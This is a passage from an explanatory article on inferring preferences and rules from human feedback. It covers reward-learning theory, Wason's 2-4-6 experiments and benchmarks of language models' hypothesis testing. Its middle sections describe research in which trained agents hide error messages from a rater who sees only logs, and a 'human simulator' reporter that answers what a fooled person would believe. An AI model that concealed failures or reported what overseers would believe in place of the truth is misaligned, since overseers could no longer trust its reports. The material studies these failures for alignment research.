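| Wants replies that break the refund rule | Usually gives the verdict it wants least, with lapses when a greeting is friendly | A rare success |

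The last row reverses both the planner and the reward function in the first. If R is the reward function and p the planner, the reversed planner −p treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives p(−(−R)) = p(R), which is the same behaviour. An assistant trying to help would do opposite things for the people in these two rows. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues to this problem. It shows that whatever an agent does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the largest loss possible under any reward function.

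Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a preference for simple hypotheses favours the silly pairs rather than removing them, even though no-free-lunch results usually matter little when the learner has such a preference. In their argument, an object's complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

1. A program that produces a fitting pair needs only one more instruction, to run the planner on the reward function, and it produces the behaviour. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
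2. A few instructions turn the behaviour into the person who wants nothing, or the person who wants exactly what they do. These pairs are therefore about as simple as a fitting pair can be.
3. Two minus signs turn any pair into its reverse, so the true pair and its reverse are about equally simple.
4. The true pair also records which acts are mistakes and how bad they are. The behaviour doesn't contain this information, so the true pair is more complicated than the silly ones.

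If each extra bit of program length halves a pair's prior probability, a true pair that is only 20 bits longer than a silly one starts out about a million times less probable, and no data can improve those odds.

The argument for the first three steps holds for any programming language in which instructions such as "pick the highest-scoring option" are brief, but a contrived language could encode the true pair as a single symbol. Goodman met the same difficulty with "green" and "grue". Step 4 is a conjecture. To support it, Armstrong and Mindermann describe an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A correct pair would have to specify how large this effect is, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They also cite evidence that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, between people,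 and within one person after hearing an argument. This makes the conjecture plausible, but someone could still find a short description of human error. Even then, the learner could not tell whether the supervisor wants good replies or bad ones, because of step 3.

### Assumptions about how people go wrong

One objection is that the same argument would apply to physics, where it seems to cause no problem. A physicist also explains observations by two hidden things, the laws of nature and the starting conditions, and could always replace the laws with a list of everything that happened. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* answers that when two physical theories make identical predictions, it doesn't matter in practice which one a physicist uses. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also make identical predictions, but anyone who wants to satisfy the preferences has to choose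 between them.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had encountered a similar difficulty in a more practical setting. *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* examines a plan in which an AI system infers a user's preferences from what the user says and does, then helps to satisfy them. The problem is "easy" because it allows unlimited data about human behaviour and unlimited computing power. It is still hard because a system that predicts people perfectly also reproduces their mistakes. A perfect model of the shop's supervisor, for example, would also approve 110. To do better than the supervisor, the learner needs a model of the supervisor's mistakes, which better predictions don't provide.

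People nevertheless judge each other's wishes and errors all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they can't have learned from observing behaviour alone. Asking the supervisor still requires such assumptions, because an answer is more behaviour, and the reversed planner would make a person misdescribe their own wishes too. But we can rule out the last row of the table by assuming only that people seldom want the opposite of what they calmly say they want. So inferring values isn't hopeless, but the theorem means that somebody has to choose the assumptions, and that behaviour will never show that the choice was wrong.

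In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues assume that people plan with limited search and replan as they go. With this assumption, their system can infer a goal even from actions that fail to reach it, because some failures become much more likely than others.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers a person who is still finding out what they like, such as a viewer who samples several genres before settling on thrillers. If we assume only that the viewer's average loss from poor choices shrinks to zero, an observer who always names the viewer's latest choice as the best one does almost as well as the viewer. But no method can recover how much the viewer likes the other genres, because someone who has settled on thrillers gives no further information about comedies.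 An observer can recover how much more the viewer likes one genre than another under the stronger assumption that the viewer's estimates approach the truth while their choices keep following a logistic rule with known sharpness. If that sharpness is 1, a viewer who ends up choosing thrillers 60% of the time and comedies 30% values a thriller more by ln 2 (about 0.69).

### A rater who sees only part of what happened

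A rater with sensible values and reasoning can still mislead a learner if the rater doesn't see everything. In an early experiment at OpenAI, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but people approved because it seemed to be holding the ball from the camera's angle.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed the case of a rater who sees an observation, such as a log file, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges the episode by its average reward under that belief. The reward model's designers assume that the rater saw everything. With unlimited data, training then finds the policy whose results look best to the rater on average, which may not be the best policy.

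For each episode, the rater's *overestimation error* is the amount by which it looks better than it is, or zero if it doesn't. The *underestimation error* is the amount by which it looks worse than it is, or zero. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy shows

- *deceptive inflation* if it looks better and its average overestimation error is larger;
- *overjustification* if it is actually worse and its average underestimation error is smaller.

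Deceptive inflation requires no intention to deceive. An example of overjustification is a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving to an adviser that last week's work got done, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

Lang and colleagues prove that when training goes wrong in this way, at least one of the two must occur. Suppose the trained policy looks better than the best policy but is worse. Then the gap between how good it looks and how good it is must be wider. On average that gap equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error, so either the former has risen or the latter has fallen. (The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.)

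In their main example, an agent setting up software on a computer installs some drivers, for a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, which adds 10 if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The rater reads only the log. The agent can add a command that hides error messages, so that after a failure the log looks as if the agent had stopped after the drivers. The reward for a hidden failure is 1 lower than for an open one, because the rater dislikes concealment.

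Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and a rater who sees a log with nothing about CUDA thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped or hidden a failure. The true value of stopping is 1 and that of a hidden failure is −5, so the rater values this log at −2. The rater values an open failure correctly, at −4. Hiding errors therefore improves the agent's rating whenever the installation fails.

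| | Stop after drivers | Install, normal log | Install, errors hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion: true average | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| How it looks to the rater | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion: true average | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| How it looks to the rater | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.86 |

In the upper case, normal logging is best, but training favors hiding errors, which is deceptive inflation. Even a suspicious rater prefers an install with hidden errors until their suspicion passes 5/6 (about 83%), because a log that probably hides a failure looks better than one that definitely shows it.

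In the lower case the rater is suspicious enough, but another failure appears, called overjustification. The installation will probably fail, so the agent should stop after the drivers. But an agent that stops looks as if it is hiding something. Training therefore selects the open attempt, which scores 3.5 lower on average than stopping and serves only to show that the agent has nothing to hide.

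### Taking the rater's beliefs into account

Now suppose the learner knows what the rater believes after each observation. It can then treat approval of the robot hand as approval of grasping the ball, which is what the rater thought had happened. Lang and colleagues showed that the feedback still leaves undetermined a harmless constant and exactly those changes to the reward function that alter the value of some episodes but average out to zero under every belief the rater forms.

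The CUDA example contains such a change. When the installation succeeds, the log is the same whether or not the agent added the command that hides errors. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, the feedback determines only the average of their rewards. A reward of 10 for each case fits the feedback, but so does −90 for success with normal logging and 110 for success with hidden errors. An agent trained on the second pair of rewards would hide errors, even though the learner modelled the rater's beliefs correctly.

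In another of the paper's examples, the ambiguity disappears. The agent installs Python and may then install the NumPy package. By default the log shows only errors, so a quiet success looks the same as stopping after Python. Suppose the rater sees such a log, thinks there is a 90% chance of a quiet success, and judges the episode to be worth 4.5 more than stopping. The learner knows what stopping is worth, because every step in the stopping episode also occurs in episodes that the log records completely, and the rewards of steps add up. So it can divide 4.5 by 0.9 and find that a quiet success is worth 5 more than stopping.

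Lang and colleagues tested the idea with simulated raters in four settings. Ordinary reward learning led to a suboptimal policy in all four. When the learner took the rater's beliefs into account, it found the best policy in three, failing only in the CUDA example with 50% suspicion. One of the three successes was luck, since in theory the feedback in that setting was ambiguous too. These are tiny problems with artificial raters, so the results confirm the mathematics more than they show that the method would work on people.

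*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) assumes that the rater thinks about a limited number of features, which is more realistic than assuming the rater has a probability for every possible history of a computer. Each outcome has some amount of each feature, and the rater attaches a worth to each feature. The outcome's total worth is the sum of each amount times its feature's worth. The rater's feedback is the same sum, but with the amounts the rater *believes* are present.

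A rater who reviews computer code might value validity at 2 and a security hole at −5. One program is valid but has a hole that the rater misses, so it scores 2. If the rater never notices a hole in any program, the feedback gives no information about the value of holes, and a learned reward could even favour them. If the rater does spot the hole in another valid program, that program scores −3. A learner with a record of what the rater noticed each time can then work out that a hole is worth −5 and correct the first program's rating from 2 to −3.

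So raters don't have to catch every problem. Lang and Forré prove that all ambiguity is removed if the feature amounts of every possible outcome are a weighted combination (negative weights allowed) of feature amounts that the rater believes are present for some observation. The condition requires that, for every harmful feature that could occur, the rater sometimes believes it is present. This is much weaker than perfect supervision, but it is still demanding for harms that no rater can recognise at all.

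The learner also doesn't need the rater's exact features. It can use a different model of the rater if that model can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal activity of a large AI model. To imitate the rater's blind spots, they would prompt the AI model to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable version of it. They call this the most speculative part of their proposal and have not tested it. A model that writes what a fooled person would write may still represent the truth internally, in which case its features would lack the person's blind spots.

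### Honest answers and answers people would believe

If an AI system knows more than the rater about what happened, training it to answer questions truthfully meets the same problem, as Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explained in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center. They start with a model that predicts what cameras and other sensors will record. A planner uses the predictions to choose actions that make the recordings look good, but some of those actions may tamper with the cameras.

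*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of a system that guards a diamond in a vault. Developers want to add a *reporter*, a part of the system that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on situations that people can judge, using people's answers as labels. An honest reporter would translate what the system knows into an answer. A *human simulator* would work out what a person watching the vault's camera recordings would believe, and give that as its answer.

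| Situation | Human label | Honest reporter | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in place, camera working | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond stolen, camera shows an empty stand | No | No | No |
| Diamond stolen, thief puts a photograph of it before the camera | Yes | No | Yes |

The two reporters agree wherever the human is right, so no number of correct labels can distinguish them. If a situation like the last one gets into the training data, the mistaken label counts against the honest reporter and favors the simulator. Developers can install more sensors and spend longer on each label, and a person with better evidence would not be fooled by the photograph. But a simulator could imitate this better-informed person too, and correct labels would not distinguish it from the honest reporter, even though the two would disagree about any theft that still fooled that person.

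Whether training produces an honest reporter or a simulator therefore depends on its inductive bias. An honest reporter has to translate the system's representation of a vault into human words, which may be complicated if the system's concepts are very different from ours. A simulator has to model a person's reasoning, which could also be complicated, unless the system has already learned to do that to predict what people will say. One possible strategy is to penalise slow answers and train on questions where simulating a person takes a lot of computation but looking up the answer in the system's existing knowledge takes little. This requires knowing how the system stores its knowledge, and a simulator with good shortcuts might be just as fast as an honest reporter.

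Researchers have tried several partial approaches since 2021, but in 2024 Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved. Some researchers have read answers directly from a model's internal activity instead of its words. Lang and Forré cite work by Azaria and Mitchell and by Burns and colleagues in which a simple formula applied to that activity can sometimes separate true statements from false ones, even when the model's output is false. This is encouraging for statements people can check, but if researchers use people's labels to choose the formula, it may track what people believe instead of what is true, and those labels can't distinguish the two. Lang and colleagues also mention work by Mallen and Belrose on the best mixture of a few expensive, well-informed judgements with many cheap ones. This reduces the number of wrong labels, but it can't supply a correct label when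 no one can give one.

### Many raters treated as one

Companies pool many people's judgements and fit a single reward function to them. Even if each rater follows a known rule perfectly, the pooled judgements may not match any one rater's rule, because the data don't record which kind of person gave each answer.

Suppose 60% of users prefer a short answer and value it 3 units more than a detailed one. The other 40% need the details and value the detailed answer 10 units more. On average the detailed answer is better by 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 3 = 2.2. If each rater's choices follow the logistic curve, raters in the larger group choose the short answer 95% of the time and those in the smaller group almost never do, so the short answer is chosen 57% of the time overall. A reward model fitted as if there were a single kind of rater scores the short answer about 0.29 higher. The strength of the minority's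 need has little effect on this result, because people who already pick the detailed answer almost every time can't pick it much more often.

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied this problem under the name *hidden context*. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026), they showed that the standard reward model ranks answers as the *Borda count* would, a voting method that scores each answer by its average chance of beating the others. The ranking therefore depends on which other answers are in the data. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. B ranks first with a score of 0.7, and A scores 0.6. If C is removed, A ranks first, because 60% of raters prefer it to B.

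| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score, A and B only | 0.6 | 0.4 | – |
| Borda score, all three | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Adding C to the comparisons moves B from second place to first, even though every rater thinks C is worse than B and nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. A developer who looked only at the fitted scores could not tell that the winner depended on which answers were compared.

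With three groups, there may be no scores that fit the pooled choices. If a third of the raters rank the answers A, B, C, a third B, C, A and a third C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. To fit these rates, A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A, which is impossible. The best-fitting reward model gives all three answers the same score, although every rater has a definite favourite.

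Dong and colleagues show that giving a reward model more detailed information about answers can make this problem worse. The cycle doesn't arise if the model can't tell A from C. As the model learns finer distinctions, it loses less information about what people prefer, but more of those preferences conflict. In their experiments with ratings of jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

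### How small errors in the rater model grow

Any practical model of raters will be somewhat wrong. Lang and colleagues cite work by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate as showing that a wrong model of how people choose can lead to wrong conclusions about their rewards. Some kinds of error distort these conclusions more than others.

Some errors in the learner's assumptions about the rater are harmless. If a rater is twice as consistent as the learner assumes, the learner infers differences in reward that are twice their true size, but the same actions remain best, even when the choice is among gambles.

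An error about what the rater believes is more serious. In the NumPy example, a quiet success was worth 5 more than stopping, and the learner found this by dividing 4.5 by 90%, the probability the rater gave to a quiet success. A learner that took this probability to be 80% would get 5.6, which is close enough for most purposes. But if the rater thinks a quiet success is only 5% likely, the log looks just 0.25 better than stopping. A learner that takes the probability to be 1% would then divide 0.25 by 1% and get 25, which is five times too high, even though its estimate of the probability is off by only four percentage points.

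Lang and colleagues prove a general bound that agrees with both calculations. If knowing the rater's beliefs exactly would leave no ambiguity, then a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the learned rewards. The constant of proportionality grows as the situation gets closer to being ambiguous, for example when the rater hardly considers one of the possibilities.

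That bound assumes unlimited feedback, so it doesn't cover the unrated answers that a language model writes during training. Suppose each friendly sentence in a reply leads the shop's supervisor to rate the reply 0.1 too high, and the learner treats the extra 0.1 as part of what the supervisor values. Typical replies contain two such sentences, so the learned reward for them is 0.2 too high, an error few tests would detect. If the learned reward keeps adding 0.1 per friendly sentence, a language model that writes sixty of them gains 6, more than the 5 it loses by leaving out a refund.

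## Experiments in which people and language models search for a hidden rule

The raters in the last section misled the learner because they had hidden beliefs, saw only part of what happened or disagreed with each other. Psychologists have studied a much easier situation, in which the judge applies one simple rule without error and answers as many questions as the learner wants. Many people still end up with the wrong rule, mostly because of the questions they choose.

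### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule about how three numbers are related. Students could test as many other sets of three numbers (*triples*) as they liked. They wrote down each triple with a reason for choosing it, and the experimenter then said whether it fitted the rule. When they felt highly confident, they announced a rule. If it was wrong, the experimenter told them so and they carried on until they found the rule, gave up or reached the 45-minute limit.

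The hidden rule was "three numbers in increasing order". Of the 29 students, six were right on their first announcement, 22 were wrong, and one never announced a rule. Ten more were right on their second announcement, and 21 in all eventually found the rule. Nearly all the wrong rules were too specific. The most common first announcement was "increasing by two".

The table shows how four rules that fit 2, 4, 6 would judge some other triples.

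| Triple | Consecutive even numbers | Increasing by two | Increasing in equal steps | Increasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 1, 3, 5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 3, 10, 17 | no | no | yes | yes |
| 1, 4, 9 | no | no | no | yes |
| 6, 4, 2 | no | no | no | no |

A "yes" to 8, 10, 12 is consistent with all four rules, and so is a "no" to 6, 4, 2. A "yes" to 1, 4, 9 eliminates three of them. Wason pointed out that when a guess is too narrow, only a "yes" to a triple that doesn't fit it can refute it.

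One first-year student worked through this table almost line by line. She tried 8, 10, 12 and two similar triples, then 1, 3, 5, and announced that each number was two more than the one before. She next announced three differently worded rules about equal steps, all wrong. Then she tried 1, 4, 9 and found the correct rule, 17 minutes after starting.

The students who were right first time had tried 8 triples on average before announcing their rule, and those who were wrong had tried 3.7. Wason also calculated the ratio of triples that conflicted with a student's stated reasons to triples that fitted them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the students who were right and 0.24 for those who were wrong, and 15 of the 22 who were wrong tried no conflicting triples. When students were told that a rule was wrong, the next triple they tried still fitted that rule more than half the time.

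Random triples would have been a better test than more triples that go up by two. Three whole numbers picked at random from 1 to 100 are in increasing order about one time in six, and they hardly ever go up by exactly two. Five random triples therefore have about a 59% chance of including one that refutes "increasing by two".

The 21 eventual successes overstate what the students learned from judgements on triples, because the experimenter also told them when a whole rule was wrong. This feedback is close to an answer to one of Angluin's equivalence queries, and people who rate single cases don't provide it. The six first-time successes are a better guide to what the students learned from the judgements alone.

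These students chose every case themselves, always received correct answers and were looking for a rule that could be stated in a few words. A model trained on thumbs-up data usually has none of these advantages. The experiment is therefore good evidence that badly chosen questions can leave a rule ambiguous even when nothing else is wrong, but it doesn't show how much good questions would help with a complicated rule or an unreliable judge.

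### When positive tests work

Many psychologists took Wason's result as evidence of *confirmation bias*, a tendency to look for support for one's beliefs. Klayman and Ha's (1987) *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* argues that this interpretation confuses looking for support with using positive tests. A *positive test* asks about a case that the learner's guess accepts, and a *negative test* asks about a case that it rejects. Wason's students mostly used positive tests, but these can also refute a guess, depending on how the guess is related to the actual rule. For example, if the guess is "increasing by two" and the rule is "increasing numbers", positive tests can't refute the guess, because every sequence that fits the guess also fits the rule.

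| Actual rule | The guess is | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | too narrow | none exists | 2, 4, 7 |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | 1, 3, 5 | none exists |
| Three even numbers | overlapping | 1, 3, 5 | 4, 6, 2 |

If the guess and the rule have no cases in common, every positive test refutes the guess. This can't happen in Wason's task if the guess fits 2, 4, 6, since that triple also fits the rule.

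The learner in the shop settled on a rule that was too narrow, "the customer asked and the reply offers", so only a negative test, such as asking about 000, could have exposed the mistake.

A learner doesn't know whether its guess is too narrow or too broad, but it can estimate which kind of test is more likely to find an error. Suppose the rule accepts 100 of 1,000 possible cases, and the guess also accepts 100, of which 60 are correct. A positive test, which tries a case the guess accepts, refutes the guess 40% of the time. The 40 cases that the guess misses are among the 900 it rejects, so a negative test refutes it only about 4% of the time. Klayman and Ha show that positive tests have the advantage whenever the rule accepts fewer than half of all cases and the guess accepts about as many as the rule. They argue that both conditions are common. Someone studying a rare disease, for example,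 will usually learn more by examining people thought to be at risk than by looking for patients among everyone else. Wason's task violates the second condition, because the guess "numbers increasing by two" accepts far fewer triples than the rule "increasing numbers".

The best test also depends on which mistakes matter most to avoid. An employer who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should check the applicants who seem competent, which is a positive test. A doctor worried about missing cases of an infectious disease should recheck people who seem healthy. Someone who only has to produce acceptable triples can keep adding two and never get a "no".

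### DAX and MED

In 1980 Ryan Tweney and colleagues made Wason's task much easier without changing the information in the answers. They asked people to find two rules, one for "DAX" triples and one for "MED" triples. Increasing triples were DAX and all others were MED, so "MED" meant the same as "no" in the original task. Gale and Ball (2005) report in *Contrast-Class Cues and Dual Goal Facilitation in Wason's 2-4-6 Task* that about 20% of people solve the standard task, while over 60% commonly solve the two-rule version.

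One explanation is that people keep using positive tests but now have two guesses to test. Klayman and Ha note that participants in the DAX/MED version used even fewer negative tests than usual. But a positive test of one guess can also serve as a negative test of the other. For example, someone who thinks that DAX triples rise in equal steps and MED triples in unequal steps may try 1, 4, 9 as an example of MED and be surprised to hear "DAX".

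Gale and Ball suspected that the contrast between the two categories mattered more. They gave the DAX/MED task to 43 students, who each tried exactly ten triples and then had one guess at the rules. Everyone heard that 2, 4, 6 was DAX. Of the 23 students who also heard that 6, 4, 2 was MED, 17 (74%) found the DAX rule, compared with 4 of the 20 (20%) who heard instead that 4, 4, 4 was MED. The second rate is no better than usual for the standard task, so the new labels were not enough by themselves. Gale and Ball attribute the difference to 6, 4, 2 drawing attention to direction and 4, 4, 4 drawing attention to whether the numbers are different. Some students in the second group did announce "three different numbers".

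Neither example eliminates any of the four rules in the earlier table, because all four reject both 6, 4, 2 and 4, 4, 4. The better example must have helped mainly by changing which rules the students thought of, and their test records support this. Between them, the 21 successful students tried only about 15 triples that rose by unequal steps, so at least six students never tried one. These students correctly announced "increasing", but every verdict they had heard also fitted "increasing in equal steps".

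Suggesting a contrast by asking people to think of opposites also helps. In *Thinking in opposites improves hypothesis testing performance in Wason's rule-discovery task*, Branchini, Bianchi and Burro (2025) asked some people to list the properties of the triple 2, 4, 6, find the opposite of each property and use the opposites to make new triples. Comparison groups only listed the properties or received no prompt. Thinking in opposites nearly doubled the success rate. People who did so repeated the same guess less often and were more aware that the direction of the numbers mattered, though they did not try more triples.

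Simply telling people to look for a "no" has worked less consistently. Branchini and colleagues review experiments by Michael Gorman and colleagues in which this advice helped people find a rule about playing cards. In the number task, it helped only in the DAX/MED version.

### Language models and number rules

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave language models a version of Wason's task. They wrote sets of four rules and found triples that fitted all four. For example, −9, 55, −71 fits "all odd", "the middle number is the largest", "mixed signs" and "at least one multiple of 3". One of the four was the hidden rule. The model had 45 turns, and in each it guessed the rule and then tried a triple. It received a yes or no for the triple but no feedback on the guess. A game counted as a success if any guess was right, and the model did not have to identify which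 one.

Each model played 80 games under ordinary instructions and 80 under each of two prompts taken from research on people. In the "opposites" prompt, the model was told to pick a feature of the example and try a triple with the opposite feature. The other prompt used DAX and MED. Some models ran in *thinking mode*, writing out their reasoning before answering.

| Model | Thinking mode | Ordinary prompt | Opposites | DAX/MED |
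|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 73% | 78% | 78% |
| QwQ-32B | yes | 50% | 59% | 58% |
| Qwen3-32B | yes | 41% | 61% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | yes | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | yes | 34% | 48% | 58% |
| Qwen3-8B | yes | 21% | 36% | 40% |
| Qwen3-32B | no | 33% | 36% | 10% |
| Qwen3-14B | no | 23% | 29% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | no | 21% | 38% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | no | 11% | 16% | 14% |
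| Qwen3-8B | no | 6% | 6% | 8% |

Jhaveri and colleagues count these as eleven models, although three appear twice. They report that the borrowed prompts raised average success from 42% to 56%, which matches the figures for the six models in thinking mode. The five models without thinking mode averaged 19% under ordinary instructions, 25% with opposites and 13% with DAX and MED. Evidently, a wording that helps people can lower the success of a model that can't reason at length about it.

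GPT-4o did especially poorly. With ordinary instructions, it found nine of the 80 rules, all on its first guess, before it had tried any triples. In the other 71 games, it tried triples but never found the right rule.

Under ordinary instructions, every model used more positive tests than negative ones, and models with a larger share of negative tests tended to succeed more often. But thinking mode reduced Qwen3-32B's negative tests from about one for every two positive tests to one for every seven, and still raised its success rate from 33% to 41%. Better reasoning about the answers can apparently make up for worse tests. The share of negative tests is also an imperfect measure of test quality, because some of the hidden rules were quite narrow, such as "all cube numbers", and a positive test is the right way to expose a guess that is too broad.

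A model can be trained to try opposites. After Jhaveri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on triples it had chosen under the opposites prompt, it did better on the number task without the prompt. It also improved at finding which objects switch on a machine, a task that psychologists devised for children. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, where it had up to five more attempts after a wrong answer, its final score rose from 33% to 60%. The larger Qwen3-32B went from 73% to 80%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

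### Rules about categories of things

The 2-4-6 task is probably in language models' training data, so *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) used words instead of numbers. In one game the hidden rule was "animal", and the three starting examples, a pocketed bat, a skimmer and a tarsier, were all vertebrates. A model's first guess was therefore likely to be too narrow, as in Wason's task. In each of 20 turns, the model could either propose three more items and be told whether all three fitted the rule, or guess the rule and be told whether the guess was right.

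Twelve models played 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of its games, GPT-OSS-120B in 68%, GLM-5 in 58%, DeepSeek-V3.1 in 41%, MiniMax-M2.5 in 35%, Qwen3.5-9B in 21% and GPT-5-Nano in 12%. The other five models were GPT-5-Mini, GPT-OSS-20B, Kimi-K2.5, Llama-4-Maverick and Mistral-Small-24B.

Models that used a higher share of positive tests tended to have lower success rates. The rank correlation between the two was −0.78, where −1 would mean that one ranking was the exact reverse of the other. GPT-5.2-Chat's tests were positive 27% of the time, compared with 66% to 82% for the models that did not reason before answering. The pattern also appears within a single model, where differences in ability between models can't explain it. GPT-5.2-Chat used positive tests 20% of the time in games it won and 50% in games it lost. This comparison still doesn't fully isolate the effect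 of the questions, because hard games may lead to both more positive tests and more failures. Games with the rule "artifact" had the highest share of positive tests and the lowest success rates.

In one game, a well-chosen question helped GPT-5.2-Chat find the hidden rule. The examples were a thermoreceptor, a lateral line and a third eye, and the model wrongly guessed "sensory organs or sensory receptors". It then asked about a heart, a kidney and a lung, was told "yes", and correctly guessed "anatomical body parts".

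In the second game the rule was "artifact" and the examples were a relay, a primary coil and a solenoid. The model soon learned that gears, springs and pulleys also fitted, and that a rock, a tree and a river together did not. It guessed "man-made components of engineered systems", which was close. Then it guessed that the words all contained the letter "o", and gave "chair", "car" and "computer" as evidence, although "chair", "car" and "relay" have no "o". Nine of its 14 tests in this game were negative, so a shortage of negative tests doesn't explain the failure. The model was considering rules that earlier answers had ruled out. Bertolazzi and colleagues found guesses about spelling, syllables or other surface features of words in 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost.

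In this benchmark, a separate copy of each model judged the proposed items, and human checks found that the judges' accuracy was mostly between 85% and 95%. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that the judges' mistakes made almost no difference to success, but they checked only one test and one guess in each game. Many of the games they counted as free of errors probably contained some, which weakens the finding. If a judge is right 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will get ten answers in a row right only about 35% of the time.

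### Eleusis and the decision to stop asking

Wason's students had to decide when they had enough evidence, and most of them stopped too soon. Louapre (2026), in *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, studied this decision in language models using a version of Eleusis, a card game from the 1950s. A secret rule, such as "only red cards" or "alternate between odd and even ranks", determines which cards the player may add to a line. The model plays a card from a hand of twelve, learns whether the card fits the rule, and states its best guess at the rule and how confident it is. It can then submit the guess or wait. It loses one point for each turn it waits and two for each wrong submission.

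If the model's guess is right with probability p, submitting it now instead of a turn later saves p points on average and costs 2(1 − p). It should therefore submit when p is above two-thirds. At a true 80% this gains 0.4 points on average, but when models reported 80% confidence, their guesses were often right only about 20% of the time. Submitting then loses 1.4 points on average. Most models partly made up for their overconfidence by rarely submitting a guess when they reported less than 80%. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, at its low reasoning setting, nearly always waited for 90% or more. (The measurement may exaggerate the problem a little, since a model that keeps the same wrong guess for ten turns counts as overconfident ten times.)

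Louapre tested 15 models on 26 rules, with three rounds per rule. The models were GPT 5.2 Pro, GPT 5.2, GPT 5 Mini, GPT OSS 120B and 20B, Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash at two settings, Grok 4.1, Kimi K2 Thinking, GLM 4.7, and DeepSeek R1 and V3.2. Unlike the others, GPT 5.2 Pro was not overconfident. Its stated confidence was close to its accuracy, and it solved 97% of its rounds, but it came fifth on points because it waited an average of 4.6 turns after reaching the right rule. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, with 17.3 points per round. Companies have released stronger models since these three studies, and GPT 5.2 Pro's result suggests that rules this simple may not stay difficult for long.

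Some models also made their guesses too complicated. In one round the rule was that ranks repeat in pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed the pairs, but added that cards in odd positions must be spades and those in even positions diamonds, and that each rank could appear only twice. The last condition was wrong, because the accepted cards already included three nines. The suit conditions fitted every card accepted so far but made the guess too narrow, a mistake that positive tests can't reveal. Louapre did not analyse how the models chose their cards, so the study doesn't show whether better choices would have corrected such guesses.

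In some rounds, no card the player could choose would distinguish between two possible rules. Suppose the rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card is red. The rule then accepts only red cards for the rest of the round, just as "only red cards" would. Louapre counts either guess as correct. Another round that began with a black card would distinguish the two rules immediately, but the player can't choose the first card.

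## Experiments on what people mean by approval and disapproval

In the hidden-rule games, "yes" meant only that a case fitted the rule. People who train a dog, a child or a machine use approval more loosely. Suppose the shop's supervisor says "yes" to a trainee's reply that offers the right refund but reads coldly. The supervisor may think the reply is good, may be pleased that it is better than yesterday's, or may want the trainee to keep going in that direction. If the "yes" was only encouragement, a trainee who takes it to mean the reply was good will conclude that cold replies are fine.

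Most experiments on this question use simple computer games. The experimenter sets the goal, and can therefore check what people's feedback would teach.

### Rewards that teach a dog to walk in circles

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, compared two accounts of how people teach with rewards and punishments. On the reinforcement account, people use them as incentives, arranged so that a learner who collects as much reward as possible ends up doing the task. On the communication account, people give a reward to tell the learner "that was the right move", and they expect the learner to work out what they want.

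In their game, a virtual dog starts at the bottom left of a three-by-three grid and should reach a house at the top right by going up twice and then right twice. The other four squares are a garden it should avoid. Suppose a teacher gives +1 for each correct move, including any move out of the garden, and −1 for each wrong one. The dog can then walk this loop:

| Move | Feedback | Running total |
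|---|---|---|
| Up, along the path | +1 | 1 |
| Up, along the path | +1 | 2 |
| Right, along the path | +1 | 3 |
| Down, into the garden | −1 | 2 |
| Down, still in the garden | −1 | 1 |
| Left, back to the start | +1 | 2 |

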